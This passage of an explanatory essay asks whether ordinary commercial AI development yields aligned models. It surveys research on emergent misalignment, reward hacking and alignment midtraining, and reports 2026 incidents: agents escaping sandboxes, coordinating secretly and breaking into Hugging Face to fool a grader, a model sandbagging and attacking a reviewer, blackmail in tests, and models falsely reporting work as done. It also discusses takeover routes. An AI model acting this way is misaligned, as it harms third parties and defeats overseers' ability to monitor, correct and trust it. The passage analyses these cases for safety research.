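Commercial pressure has already helped alignment at least once. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the use of people's ratings in post-training, because he and his colleagues wanted to align AI with human preferences. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said the method made public chatbots possible and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. Firms had good reason to adopt it, because a model that does what people ask is worth more than one that doesn't. But Christiano thinks the method "will probably break down at some point" as AI grows more capable, so its commercial success doesn't show that it is good enough to control a superintelligence.

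Dan Hendrycks argued in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023) that competition will make AIs selfish in the long run. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, some must survive and multiply better than others, and they must pass on the traits responsible. AI systems meet all three, because models differ, firms keep and copy some of them, and later models inherit features of earlier ones. In nature, selection produces altruism only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or between partners who can return favours. Hendrycks expected those circumstances to be missing between people and much more capable AIs. The most ruthless AIs would then spread, and could do so very fast because software copies itself quickly.

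Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine* (2024), accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but think this shows very little, because dog breeding meets them as well. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and can choose docile and obedient ones, so even fierce competition between breeders need not make the dogs aggressive.

Boudry and Friederich also point out that engineers can introduce changes on purpose, borrow ideas from rival firms and replace a whole design at once, whereas wild species mostly change by small accidental steps, with traits passed from parent to offspring. The more that engineers plan the process, the less reason there is to expect the results of blind selection.

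Competition between firms doesn't have to produce selfish AIs. The result depends on what the people choosing between AIs want and can see. Breeders who selected bulldogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, which nobody wanted. Customers who choose quick, agreeable assistants may likewise get other traits with them. When firms copy each other's training methods, they can also copy hidden flaws.

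Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AIs "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, natural selection could make them very dangerous. The comparison with domestic animals therefore assumes that people stay in control, which is part of what the optimists need to show. They also set aside instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on natural selection.

### Faults that customers don't notice

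The market can correct only the faults that somebody sees. For example, one AI bookkeeper might make 20 obvious mistakes and two hidden ones per 1,000 jobs, while another makes 10 obvious mistakes and eight hidden ones. Customers who compare them would reasonably prefer the second, because they see fewer mistakes. But if an obvious mistake costs $100 to fix and a hidden one eventually costs $1,000, the first bookkeeper's mistakes cost $4,000 and the second's cost $9,000. The customers' preference therefore gives the makers of the first bookkeeper a reason to copy the worse product.

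Developers know more than customers do, but they have a similar problem. Christiano warns that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by learning to cheat more cleverly, much like the embezzling AIs in Karnofsky's story. Shah's argument depends on developers being able to tell when that has happened.

### Competition and caution

Developers may know about a fault but be in too much of a hurry to fix it. In 2019 Shah worried about this less than most researchers did, because a developer who raced ahead would gain only a little more power while accepting a higher risk of human extinction, which would kill the developer too. He thought this was a bad trade for everyone. He said he would worry more if the winner stood to gain control of the world, or if developers disagreed about whether the risk was real. Such disagreement matters a good deal, because a developer who doesn't believe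 in the risk won't see it as a reason to slow down.

Shah's account of work at a large company describes a milder problem. A model such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it supports, and a change that improves safety can interfere with any of the others. The company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time, and other known faults have to wait. Shah told 80,000 Hours that DeepMind does care about safety, but that outsiders would best predict its behaviour by thinking of it as apathetic. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises the problem by saying that the team already knows many useful things to do and the difficulty is implementing them.

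Launch dates add to the pressure, because a company that has to finish its safety tests before releasing a model will want the tests to be quick. Shah prefers to test for dangerous abilities at regular intervals and leave a margin for growth, because abilities tend to rise smoothly. But he thinks a model's willingness to do harm can change sharply after a small change in post-training, so developers need to test for that willingness before each launch.

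Shah's team can advise against a release, but Google's chief executive makes the final decision. Shah considers this healthy because he sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information. Under this arrangement, though, correcting faults depends on people who are also responsible for sales. They sometimes choose caution, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it paused training and shelved a release.

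### Mistakes that nobody can correct

In an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, Shah gave "planes don't crash" as one reason he was a little more optimistic. Ordinary engineering did make air travel extremely safe, but planes used to crash fairly often, and they became safer partly because investigators studied the wreckage and manufacturers changed their designs. People can learn from a disaster this way only if enough of them survive it and are still in charge.

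Shah's answer is that smaller failures will come first and teach developers what they need to know. How far that helps depends on whether a lesson from a weak AI applies to a strong one. If a weak AI hides its mistakes clumsily, developers may learn to detect hidden mistakes in general, which would protect them from a more capable AI too. They may instead learn to detect only clumsy hiding. Shah added in the same interview that knowing how to align AI isn't enough, because the managers of AI companies must also choose the right methods and apply them properly.

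### No effort, or unremarkable effort?

Very little of this is friendly AI arriving without deliberate effort. A firm that stops its assistant from insulting customers is doing product work, but most of the corrections that Shah relies on are deliberate attempts to make AI safe, even if the people making them regard them as an ordinary part of their jobs. The conscientious researchers in his 2019 scenario fix safety problems because they think it matters. DeepMind has an AGI safety team that, in his words, it "didn't need to have". According to Wiblin, Shah thinks company safety teams are probably the biggest technical influence on whether AI is safe, and he also wants expert outsiders to inspect the companies.

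The view denies that success requires a separate movement to persuade developers to care. Shah has some evidence for this. DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk and ask what had changed their minds about safety. With perhaps one exception, they named an improvement in what AI could do, such as the release of GPT-4. If seeing a powerful model is enough to make researchers take safety seriously, concern should grow as AI improves, even without a campaign.

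It is harder to say what those researchers would have done next if nobody had worked on the problem before them. They would have had no safety team to join and fewer methods to try. Shah's 2019 scenario doesn't settle this, because it includes all the work the safety field had already done. He has given no estimate for a world without that work, or for one in which companies correct only the faults that drive customers away.

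## Experiments on the values that training produces unasked

No leading developer has built a model without paying any attention to how it behaves, so nobody has directly observed what values such a model would have. Researchers have come closest with smaller experiments. Some train models from scratch and control the training text. Others test models before post-training, or teach a model one narrow habit and then test how it behaves in other ways. The results help show whether training on human text makes models more likely to have good values, and whether that effect survives further training.

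### A measured baseline

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four language models trained on different material about AI. Each had 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments), mostly from ordinary web pages.

One model trained on the unfiltered pages. Another trained on what was left after an automatic filter removed most writing about AI, from news about chatbots to stories about evil robots. The remaining two trained on the unfiltered pages plus millions of invented documents, which made up about 1% of their training text. One set of documents showed AIs behaving badly when the stakes were high, and the other showed them behaving well.

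The researchers then gave the models more than 4,000 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can build one that accepts its developers' goals, or one that keeps the current AI's goals while appearing to pass inspection. The misaligned answer always offered some advantage, such as more resources or protection from shutdown. Another AI model wrote the questions from articles and textbooks about AI safety. The invented documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions, so the textbook questions tested whether a lesson carried over to new situations.

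The table gives the share of misaligned answers:

| What the model read | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training, told "You are an AI assistant" | The same, but also told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 41% | 34% |
| Web text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
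| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 12% | 9% |

The 45% for ordinary web text is the nearest thing to a measured baseline for an AI whose values nobody tried to shape. A model that answered at random would score 50%, so this one did only slightly better than guessing, and the result doesn't mean that it wanted to deceive its developers nearly half the time.

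Some of its answers were probably close to guesses. Small models often choose an answer because of its position, and this tendency was strongest in the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers asked every question in both orders, so answers chosen purely by position are misaligned 50% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that the model chose half its answers that way. It would then have to pick the misaligned option in 40% of the rest to reach 45% overall.

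The model trained on little text about AI did better, at 31%. Its training data still included a vast amount of human writing on other subjects, so this is some evidence that human writing in general favours the better answer and that writing about AI favours the worse one. But on a separate personality test, the same model gave more manipulative and callous answers than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues think it had not learned well how an AI should behave, which pushed its answers closer to chance.

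Post-training did surprisingly little to reduce misaligned answers from the model trained on ordinary text. Its more than 100,000 safety examples mostly taught the model to refuse harmful requests from users, rather than to avoid seeking power or deceiving its developers. Other models of similar size did better on the same questions when told they were AI assistants. OLMo 3, an open model that went through a fuller version of the same kind of post-training, gave misaligned answers 14% of the time, and Meta's older Llama 2 did so 30% of the time. Training on ordinary text therefore doesn't always lead to a rate as high as the 41% this recipe produced.

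The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave slightly worse before post-training, but afterwards it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of misconduct may be easier to train out of misbehaving. Yet when they added such documents only at the very end of pretraining, the rate was 73.5% before post-training and still 47.5% afterwards. Nobody has a good explanation for why the timing matters so much.

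The documents about well-behaved AIs worked best, but the researchers wrote roughly 2,800 of them for each article question, which comes close to training on the test. The 6% result on textbook questions partly eases this concern. Fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well. General examples of good behavior may therefore help less than documents describing the specific choices an AI will face.

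These rates don't measure the chance that an AI turns out friendly. Even at 9%, a model would get through ten independent choices of this kind without a misaligned answer only 39% of the time. At 45%, it would do so about once in 400 attempts. But most bad choices wouldn't cause a catastrophe, and these models were too weak to carry out the plans they chose. The researchers also trained only one model for each condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

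### Moral judgement before post-training

A base model may contain a good deal of moral knowledge that its outputs don't show, because it was trained to continue text, not to answer questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) looked for this knowledge in four base models with between 7 and 70 billion weights.

The experiment used about 2,000 statements on everyday ethics, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". A search program marked a few of them true or false at random, then kept adding and revising marks. It favoured sets of marks in which the model could easily predict each one from all the others, and it removed contradictions. No one told the program or the model which marks were right.

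The final marks agreed with people's judgements at least 81% of the time for every model. When the researchers simply asked the Llama model with 8 billion weights, it did barely better than chance. The search also beat the chat versions of the same models, which had been through post-training.

On a second set of questions about everyday right and wrong, one model was 67% accurate when asked directly and 96% accurate with the search. It did much worse at judging which of two events was more pleasant, scoring 49% when asked directly and 60% with the search.

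This is good evidence that human text teaches models ordinary morality. The pattern that best fitted the marks was close to what most people think, presumably because most writing about right and wrong reflects those views. The marks could also have been consistent if they had followed a thief's moral code, or one in which only the speaker's interests count.

But the test measures judgement rather than conduct, so a dishonest person could also pass it. Some of the questions also came from public Reddit discussions, which may have been in the models' pretraining data. The correct answers for the second set came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, so high accuracy on that set partly reflects agreement with them.

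Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether models would affirm the same human rights for different groups, including poor people, women and members of various religions. When asked directly, the base models failed in about 12% of cases and the chat models in about 10%. With the search, the figure fell to about 4%. The models had apparently learned the principle of equal rights but didn't always apply it.

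### Preferences that nobody chose

A model can also have preferences that its developers never intended. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models of many sizes which of two outcomes they preferred. The hundreds of outcomes they compared included receiving money, saving lives and changes to the AI itself.

The researchers checked whether each model's choices were consistent. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk should also prefer tea to milk. Small models often broke this rule but large ones rarely did, so a single scale of value could describe most of a large model's choices.

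Some of the values on that scale were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o made choices as if one Japanese life were worth about ten American ones. More capable models also tended to show stronger preferences against having their values changed. Companies probably did not choose either preference on purpose.

Larger models from different developers had more similar preferences, and the researchers thought overlapping training text might be the reason. But most of the models had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't distinguish between preferences the models learned from human text and preferences that human raters rewarded.

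The method may also exaggerate how strong a model's preferences are. A model has to choose even when it has no real view, so a slight but steady leaning can look like a firm exchange rate between lives. A questionnaire also doesn't show how a model would behave when doing real tasks. GPT-4o, for example, might give the same medical advice to an American and a Japanese patient. The study is therefore better evidence that models acquire preferences nobody asked for than that they would act on them.

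### How one bad habit spreads

Even a model that behaves well can change quickly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, saying, for instance, that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions, the rate was about 6%. This spread of bad behavior beyond the narrow task that the model was trained on is called emergent misalignment.

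The researchers also trained a model on examples in which the user requested the same flawed code for a computer security class. This training did not make the model behave badly in other ways. The model seems to have learned less from the code itself than from what secretly giving a user bad code implied about the assistant.

This fits the view that models learn from human writing which traits go together, and it shows that these links can be harmful. If honesty and kindness are linked in a model, one dishonest habit may weaken both. Still, the researchers chose the bad examples deliberately, the effect was weaker in some other models, and most answers stayed normal.

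Pretraining on text about good AIs didn't protect models from this kind of damage. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned each time, and none of the four kinds of pretraining consistently did better than the others. After fine-tuning only on financial advice, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

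Developers can also cause emergent misalignment without choosing any bad examples. Reward hacking means getting the training reward without doing the intended task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might make it stop before the tests can report a failure.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew had loopholes. The model learned to cheat. At about the same time, it began to do other things that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to be aligned and cooperating with imaginary criminals. In about 12% of trials in one test, it tried to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking.

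Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misconduct remained when it worked on tasks on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting helped more. The model still cheated, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%. As in the experiment with the computer security class, the effect depended on what the behaviour seemed to imply about the assistant.

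This is the most worrying of these experiments for a firm that does only product work, because such a firm would use reinforcement learning on coding tasks simply to sell a model that programs better. But it would also have a commercial reason to close the loopholes it noticed, since customers don't want code that only appears to work. It is uncertain how often the loopholes it missed would make a model behave badly, because the Anthropic researchers taught their model the cheats and picked tasks where the cheats would succeed.

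### Self-correction and side effects

Garriga-Alonso's "basin of alignment" assumes that ordinary correction tends to improve a model that is already roughly right. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested a similar assumption by studying methods that train a model to agree with itself. In one method, the model answers a question, revises its answer and is trained on the revision, so nobody has to supply the right answer.

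The researchers gave 108 models a known fault and then applied seven such methods. Self-revision reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs and emergent misalignment in about three-quarters. But the methods, including self-revision, usually made the models more sycophantic, meaning they agreed more often with users' mistakes. Sycophancy fell in only 12–42% of runs, depending on the method.

Africa and Mani argue that making a model agree with itself tends to remove faults that depend on how a question is worded and to strengthen faults that are stable. The basin may therefore exist for some faults and not for others. Strengthening sycophancy would be particularly bad, because customers may like it, leaving the company little reason to remove it. However, researchers put the faults in this experiment into the models themselves, and faults that arise during ordinary training may be more or less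 stable.

Training a model to have a good trait can have side effects too. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They trained models on one value at a time and measured how much each model's support for the other values changed.

Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted how much training in one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05 (1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance). Similarity between the patterns inside the model when it applied the values was a better predictor, at 0.45, but still left much unexplained.

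This makes it harder to predict which values a model will acquire as a by-product of training for what customers want. If customers like a warm assistant, a company will train for warmth, but honesty may not come with it. Liu and colleagues cite research in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories. The by-products aren't always bad, but someone has to check for them.

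### Documents about values, and what later training does to them

Developers can train a model on documents about good conduct after pretraining and before post-training, in a stage many of them call midtraining. This helps to show how well values learned from text persist when later training rewards something else. It doesn't show which values arise unaided, because developers add the documents deliberately.

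In Anthropic's *Model Spec midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues gave models documents about a model spec, a developer's written account of how its AI should behave. They hoped that later training on one of the spec's principles would carry over to the rest. They found that the documents influenced what models learned from later examples. *Teaching Claude why* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that models behaved better in tests of independent work that training hadn't covered. Some of that improvement survived reinforcement learning.

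OpenAI's results were less encouraging. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined the worry that models trained on stories about misbehaving AIs may come to act like them. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), the effects tended to disappear when OpenAI trained the models to reason, and more realistic tests showed no clear improvement.

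The documents helped in some conversations, especially early in reinforcement learning. Oddly, in most settings documents about misaligned AIs helped as much as documents about aligned ones. Perhaps both kinds mainly gave the models clearer ideas of good and bad conduct, which later training could use. That would also fit Tice and colleagues' result with badly behaved AIs.

Baines and colleagues ran their own test in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships. The AI can follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, or it can hire the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model with 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the fair choice later cost more, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

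The researchers repeated the experiment but changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the assistant violated the charter by hiring the cheapest crew. After this training, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still describe the charter accurately, and in conversation it said it preferred following rules to making a profit, so anyone who tested it only by talking to it would have missed the change.

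This result is less surprising given that the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so only those 164 showed which one the assistant was supposed to have. But real product training may often be similar. The honest answer is usually also the one that pleases the customer, and the few cases where they differ may decide which motive the model learns.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' effect. The documents raised another model's charter-following by 34% when the researchers then fine-tuned it on ordinary examples, but by only 8% when they instead used reinforcement learning without letting it reason in writing. When they did let it reason in writing, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still hired the cheapest crew.

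The model followed a rule less reliably when it had only read a description of it than when it had also seen examples. In one version of the test, all the examples favoured the charter but covered only five of its seven clauses. The model learned those five fully but obeyed the other two just 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter.

Baines and colleagues acknowledge that they ran most versions of the experiment only once, that its world was simple, and that AI companies may know better methods. The charter was also entirely new to the model. Ordinary morality appears throughout trillions of tokens of human writing, so it may be harder to dislodge than the rules of an imaginary shipping office.

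Training on unrelated tasks can also weaken a value. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a Llama model on about 3,000 documents that linked being a good AI with compassion for animals. That model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, while a model trained on questions and answers about animals scored 40%. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following. The gap may be exaggerated, because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the questions and answers, and the same AI model wrote the documents and marked the test.

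Tice and colleagues found that their models' tendencies lasted longer. After post-training, they trained the models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and the share of misaligned answers stayed roughly the same. The difference may be due to the amount of earlier text, since Tice and colleagues used more than five billion tokens of documents about well-behaved AIs, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about five million tokens.

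Good conduct may spread further when developers reward it directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to strengthen beneficial traits in OpenAI's models. They report that the models improved on dozens of tests, including in areas the training hadn't covered, and that the improvements held up under adversarial pressure. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't inherently harm a model's values, but developers have to choose to reward good ones.

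### Does the tilt exist, and does it last?

Training on human text probably tilts models towards good values. A base model can tell right from wrong in most everyday cases, but the evidence that it tends to act on that knowledge is much weaker, and what people write about AI seems to make it less likely to do so. The best measurement comes from small models answering multiple-choice questions, so a much larger base model could turn out better or worse.

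The tilt can survive a lot of training on unrelated tasks, but it doesn't reliably survive training that rewards something else, even in only a few examples. With only ordinary product work, whether it lasts therefore depends on what a company happens to reward. Training should mostly preserve what the model learned from people if customers notice and pay for honest work, but much of that may be lost if the model can earn the same reward by cheating or flattery.

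## What the conduct of models and developers in 2026 shows

Most of the experiments so far involved small models or faults that researchers had planted. During 2026, the public also learned a lot about how the leading models behave in real work and how their developers react when something goes wrong. This record doesn't directly show which values arise without deliberate effort, because every leading developer does some safety training. The models' faults remained after that training, and their good conduct may result from it. The record is better evidence of how easily work on capability creates unwanted faults and how soon developers notice them.

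### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task on its own) a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to get at hidden data. OpenAI meant its agents to work separately and without the internet. Many of them got around both restrictions, and over several days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they obtained some private data there and later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

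OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. One of these two, Ajeya Cotra, had warned in 2022 of an AI takeover if developers took no specific countermeasures. The third researcher was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

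Most of these agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. METR understood that it was not a "helpful-only" model, the kind developers train to assist with anything. But OpenAI removed details of the model's training from the published account, so outsiders don't know how much safety training it had. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

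The agents were trying to pass their test. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be attacked in the intended way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already worked out the hidden data by a shortcut, and handing it in would have earned them full marks. But some had read a public description of the test and believed that a grader would also check how they got the answer. The agents attacked another company largely to learn how to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

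Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and wrong. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for some hours beforehand, more than 90% joined in anyway. METR found that the agents thought the research would help everyone on the board and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt. One agent hesitated because Hugging Face had nothing to do with its task, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

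A few agents refused. One called the others' conduct "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." When another asked whether it could email a dataset's owner for access, a different agent told it not to, because that would mean manipulating a real person.

### Faults that came from training for capability

OpenAI traced part of this conduct to its own training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their intended tools didn't work. Sometimes they earned a reward after doing so, which reinforced the habit. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI also believes the secret communication grew out of training in which agents learned to work as a team.

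Nobody at OpenAI intended either habit. Both seem to be by-products of training agents to finish hard tasks and to cooperate, abilities that customers will pay for. OpenAI's agents found their own ways to cheat, unlike the model in Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking, which researchers had taught how to cheat. But they showed little of the broader malice that appeared in that experiment. Although their misconduct was extensive, nearly all of it was aimed at doing well on the test.

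OpenAI also measured how much its ordinary precautions would have helped. It had run these tests without the standing instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT. It found that restoring them could reduce the model's tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. For example, an agent that attacked systems in 20% of attempts would then do so in fewer than one in 500.

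This supports people who expect ordinary development to be enough, since any company selling an assistant would write instructions for it. But the instructions only suppress the tendency, and it comes back when somebody leaves them out, as OpenAI did here. The baseline model may also have already had a lot of safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how a model with none would behave.

### How much one incident can show

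In ExploitGym, OpenAI had told the agents to attack software, given many of them impossible tasks and let some keep trying for days. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in everyday tasks such as booking flights or tidying up a spreadsheet. But The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had disclosed cases of agents escaping from restricted test environments to cheat on tasks.

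Greenblatt (2026) took some comfort from the agents' motives, writing in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". More than 7% of the transcripts he and his colleagues studied contained faked entries, but those they noticed were small trials, and the agents meant to fool the automatic grader. This is less worrying than a plot against OpenAI's staff. But people sometimes do the grading, and an AI that has learned to deceive whatever grades its work may well deceive them too, as Karnofsky predicts in his argument about mistaken judges.

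The number of agents also matters. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them. If each had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting up a forbidden message board, the chance that at least one of 10,000 would do it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The outcome then depended on how readily the others followed, which a developer could not learn by testing agents one at a time. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues more generally that well-aligned individual systems can still form a harmful group. Most of the agents in July might have done nothing worse than cheat if they had never come into contact.

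### Corner-cutting under pressure

In an essay for the Cosmos Institute that spring, Harry Law, who thinks that models take their values from human writing, had considered another troubling record, Anthropic's long account of how its model Claude Mythos Preview behaved in tests. He picked out the worst incidents. The model apparently did badly on one test on purpose, to look less suspicious. It broke out of a restricted environment and posted the details on obscure public websites. When another model rejected its work, it tried to attack that model. In rare cases it got an answer by a forbidden method and then solved the problem again in a permitted way to avoid detection. Playing a company executive, it turned a competitor into a dependent customer and then threatened to cut off supplies.

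Law thinks these are the faults of a desperate professional. Law sees no sign of a hidden goal in the model that hid its ability, although it resembles the AI of older warnings, which conceals its real goal until it can act. The model seems to have guessed that a high score would bring more scrutiny, as people being assessed often do.

He also cites an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to emotions such as desperation and calm. When they strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model used blackmail more often in a test. They concluded that the model had largely acquired these patterns in pretraining. If so, some misconduct comes fairly directly from human writing, and developers might reduce it by training models on different text or putting them under less pressure.

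The Hugging Face incident happened after Law's essay and fits his account in many ways. The agents got carried away, deferred to whoever sounded confident and did for the group what some of them would not have done alone. People do all these things, but most people who pad an expenses claim would not commit burglary, even if their colleagues urged them to. If models had learned human limits as well as temptations, more than one agent in ten should have stayed out of the attack.

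### Early signs of something worse

Greenblatt had reached a more pessimistic view before he investigated the incident. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, he described months of using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. The models often stopped early and said they had finished. They played down problems, and on some kinds of very hard task they cheated well over half the time. He wrote that he would consider a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest.

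In several of Greenblatt's examples, a model let him believe that things were going well without telling an outright lie. He asked one model to set up some new computers. The script failed with error messages, but the model reported that the job was done. Another model built a set of test questions that gave away part of the answer, and showed him a neat sample without comment. A third compared several solutions to a problem and didn't point out that one of them was blatantly cheating. When Greenblatt asked directly, the models usually admitted the fault at once.

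Using a second model as a reviewer helped only partly. The first model's write-up sometimes persuaded the reviewer that the work had achieved something it hadn't. Reviewers did better when Greenblatt told them what kind of cheating to look for.

He guesses that training has given these models a collection of habits for appearing successful, because the people and programs that score difficult work can't always tell good work from work that looks good. He doesn't think the models have a secret plan. Law accepts the observations and gives much the same explanation, but disagrees with him about how serious the problem is and how easily developers can fix it.

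Greenblatt thinks this kind of misalignment would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it, and he describes several ways that could happen. The most immediate is that developers will soon have to rely on AIs for most AI safety research. That research is hard to check, so the AIs might produce impressive papers that don't make anyone safer. Another is that developers will train AIs on longer and longer projects. An AI that wants a project to look successful months later has reason to tamper with whatever people use to judge it, and if the AI is capable enough, taking control might be the surest way to do that.

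He still worries about how companies choose between models. Suppose two models cheat in training to get high scores. One also cheats customers, who complain, so the company changes the way it trains. The other behaves impeccably with customers, and the company keeps it. The second model may simply have learned to cheat only in training, or it may be behaving well for now because it wants power later. The company's choice favours both kinds over the first model, and the company can't use customer complaints to tell them apart.

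These are possible routes to disaster, and Greenblatt gives no figure for how likely they are. His evidence is mostly one expert's experience. He says he pushes models to the limit of what they can do and ordinary users will see less of this behaviour. Some of the faults may also be due to the models' lack of skill. Still, the developers' own measurements can't settle the matter, because he suspects they are too favourable. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet on almost everything it could measure, but its descriptions of the two earlier models had led Greenblatt to expect much better conduct than he got. He points out that a company that keeps raising its scores on a fixed set of tests may improve the scores more than the model.

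Greenblatt's forecasts bear on what a company would achieve by product work alone. He expected faults that are easy to notice and measure to improve fairly quickly, since they annoy customers. For work like his own, he gave about a 70% chance that they would be much reduced within a year and about 45% that they would almost disappear. But he thought it very likely that similar faults would persist in work that even experts find hard to judge. Law's remedies, such as better review and rewards for honest reports of failure, have the same limit, because they need a reviewer who can tell when a report is honest.

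### Did the developers correct themselves?

OpenAI had several chances to stop the July attack. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity crashed an internal service on 4 July, the managers who dealt with it didn't know how significant the earlier findings were. Security staff repaired the service, wiping the messages in the process, and the tests resumed. The agents had a new board by 8 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

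Models like these write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI uses other AI systems to read that reasoning and report anything suspicious. It ran this monitoring on much of its training but not on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

As Shah predicted, small failures came first, but for about two months OpenAI didn't learn enough from them. It then learned a lot from a bigger failure that was still far from a catastrophe. According to CyberScoop, the company concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to sell, kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to safety work. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe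 alerts, it expects staff to halt the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It has since shelved a release.

OpenAI is also changing its training to reward agents for saying that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also includes pretraining in the plans for better alignment, which makes sense if the text a model is trained on affects how it behaves.

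A firm that cared only about sales would have paid for some of this, because customers don't want agents that attack strangers' computers, and the owners of those computers may sue. It is less clear that such a firm would have stopped profitable training to get more evidence about alignment. OpenAI says that stopping came at significant cost. Much of the response also relied on earlier safety research, including the methods for monitoring a model's reasoning. Without that research, a company with the same motives would have had fewer ways to respond.

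One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the July incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get. The agents involved left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to find. The incident would be the last warning if the next agents to go wrong were good enough to cover their tracks.

### AI that people can't check

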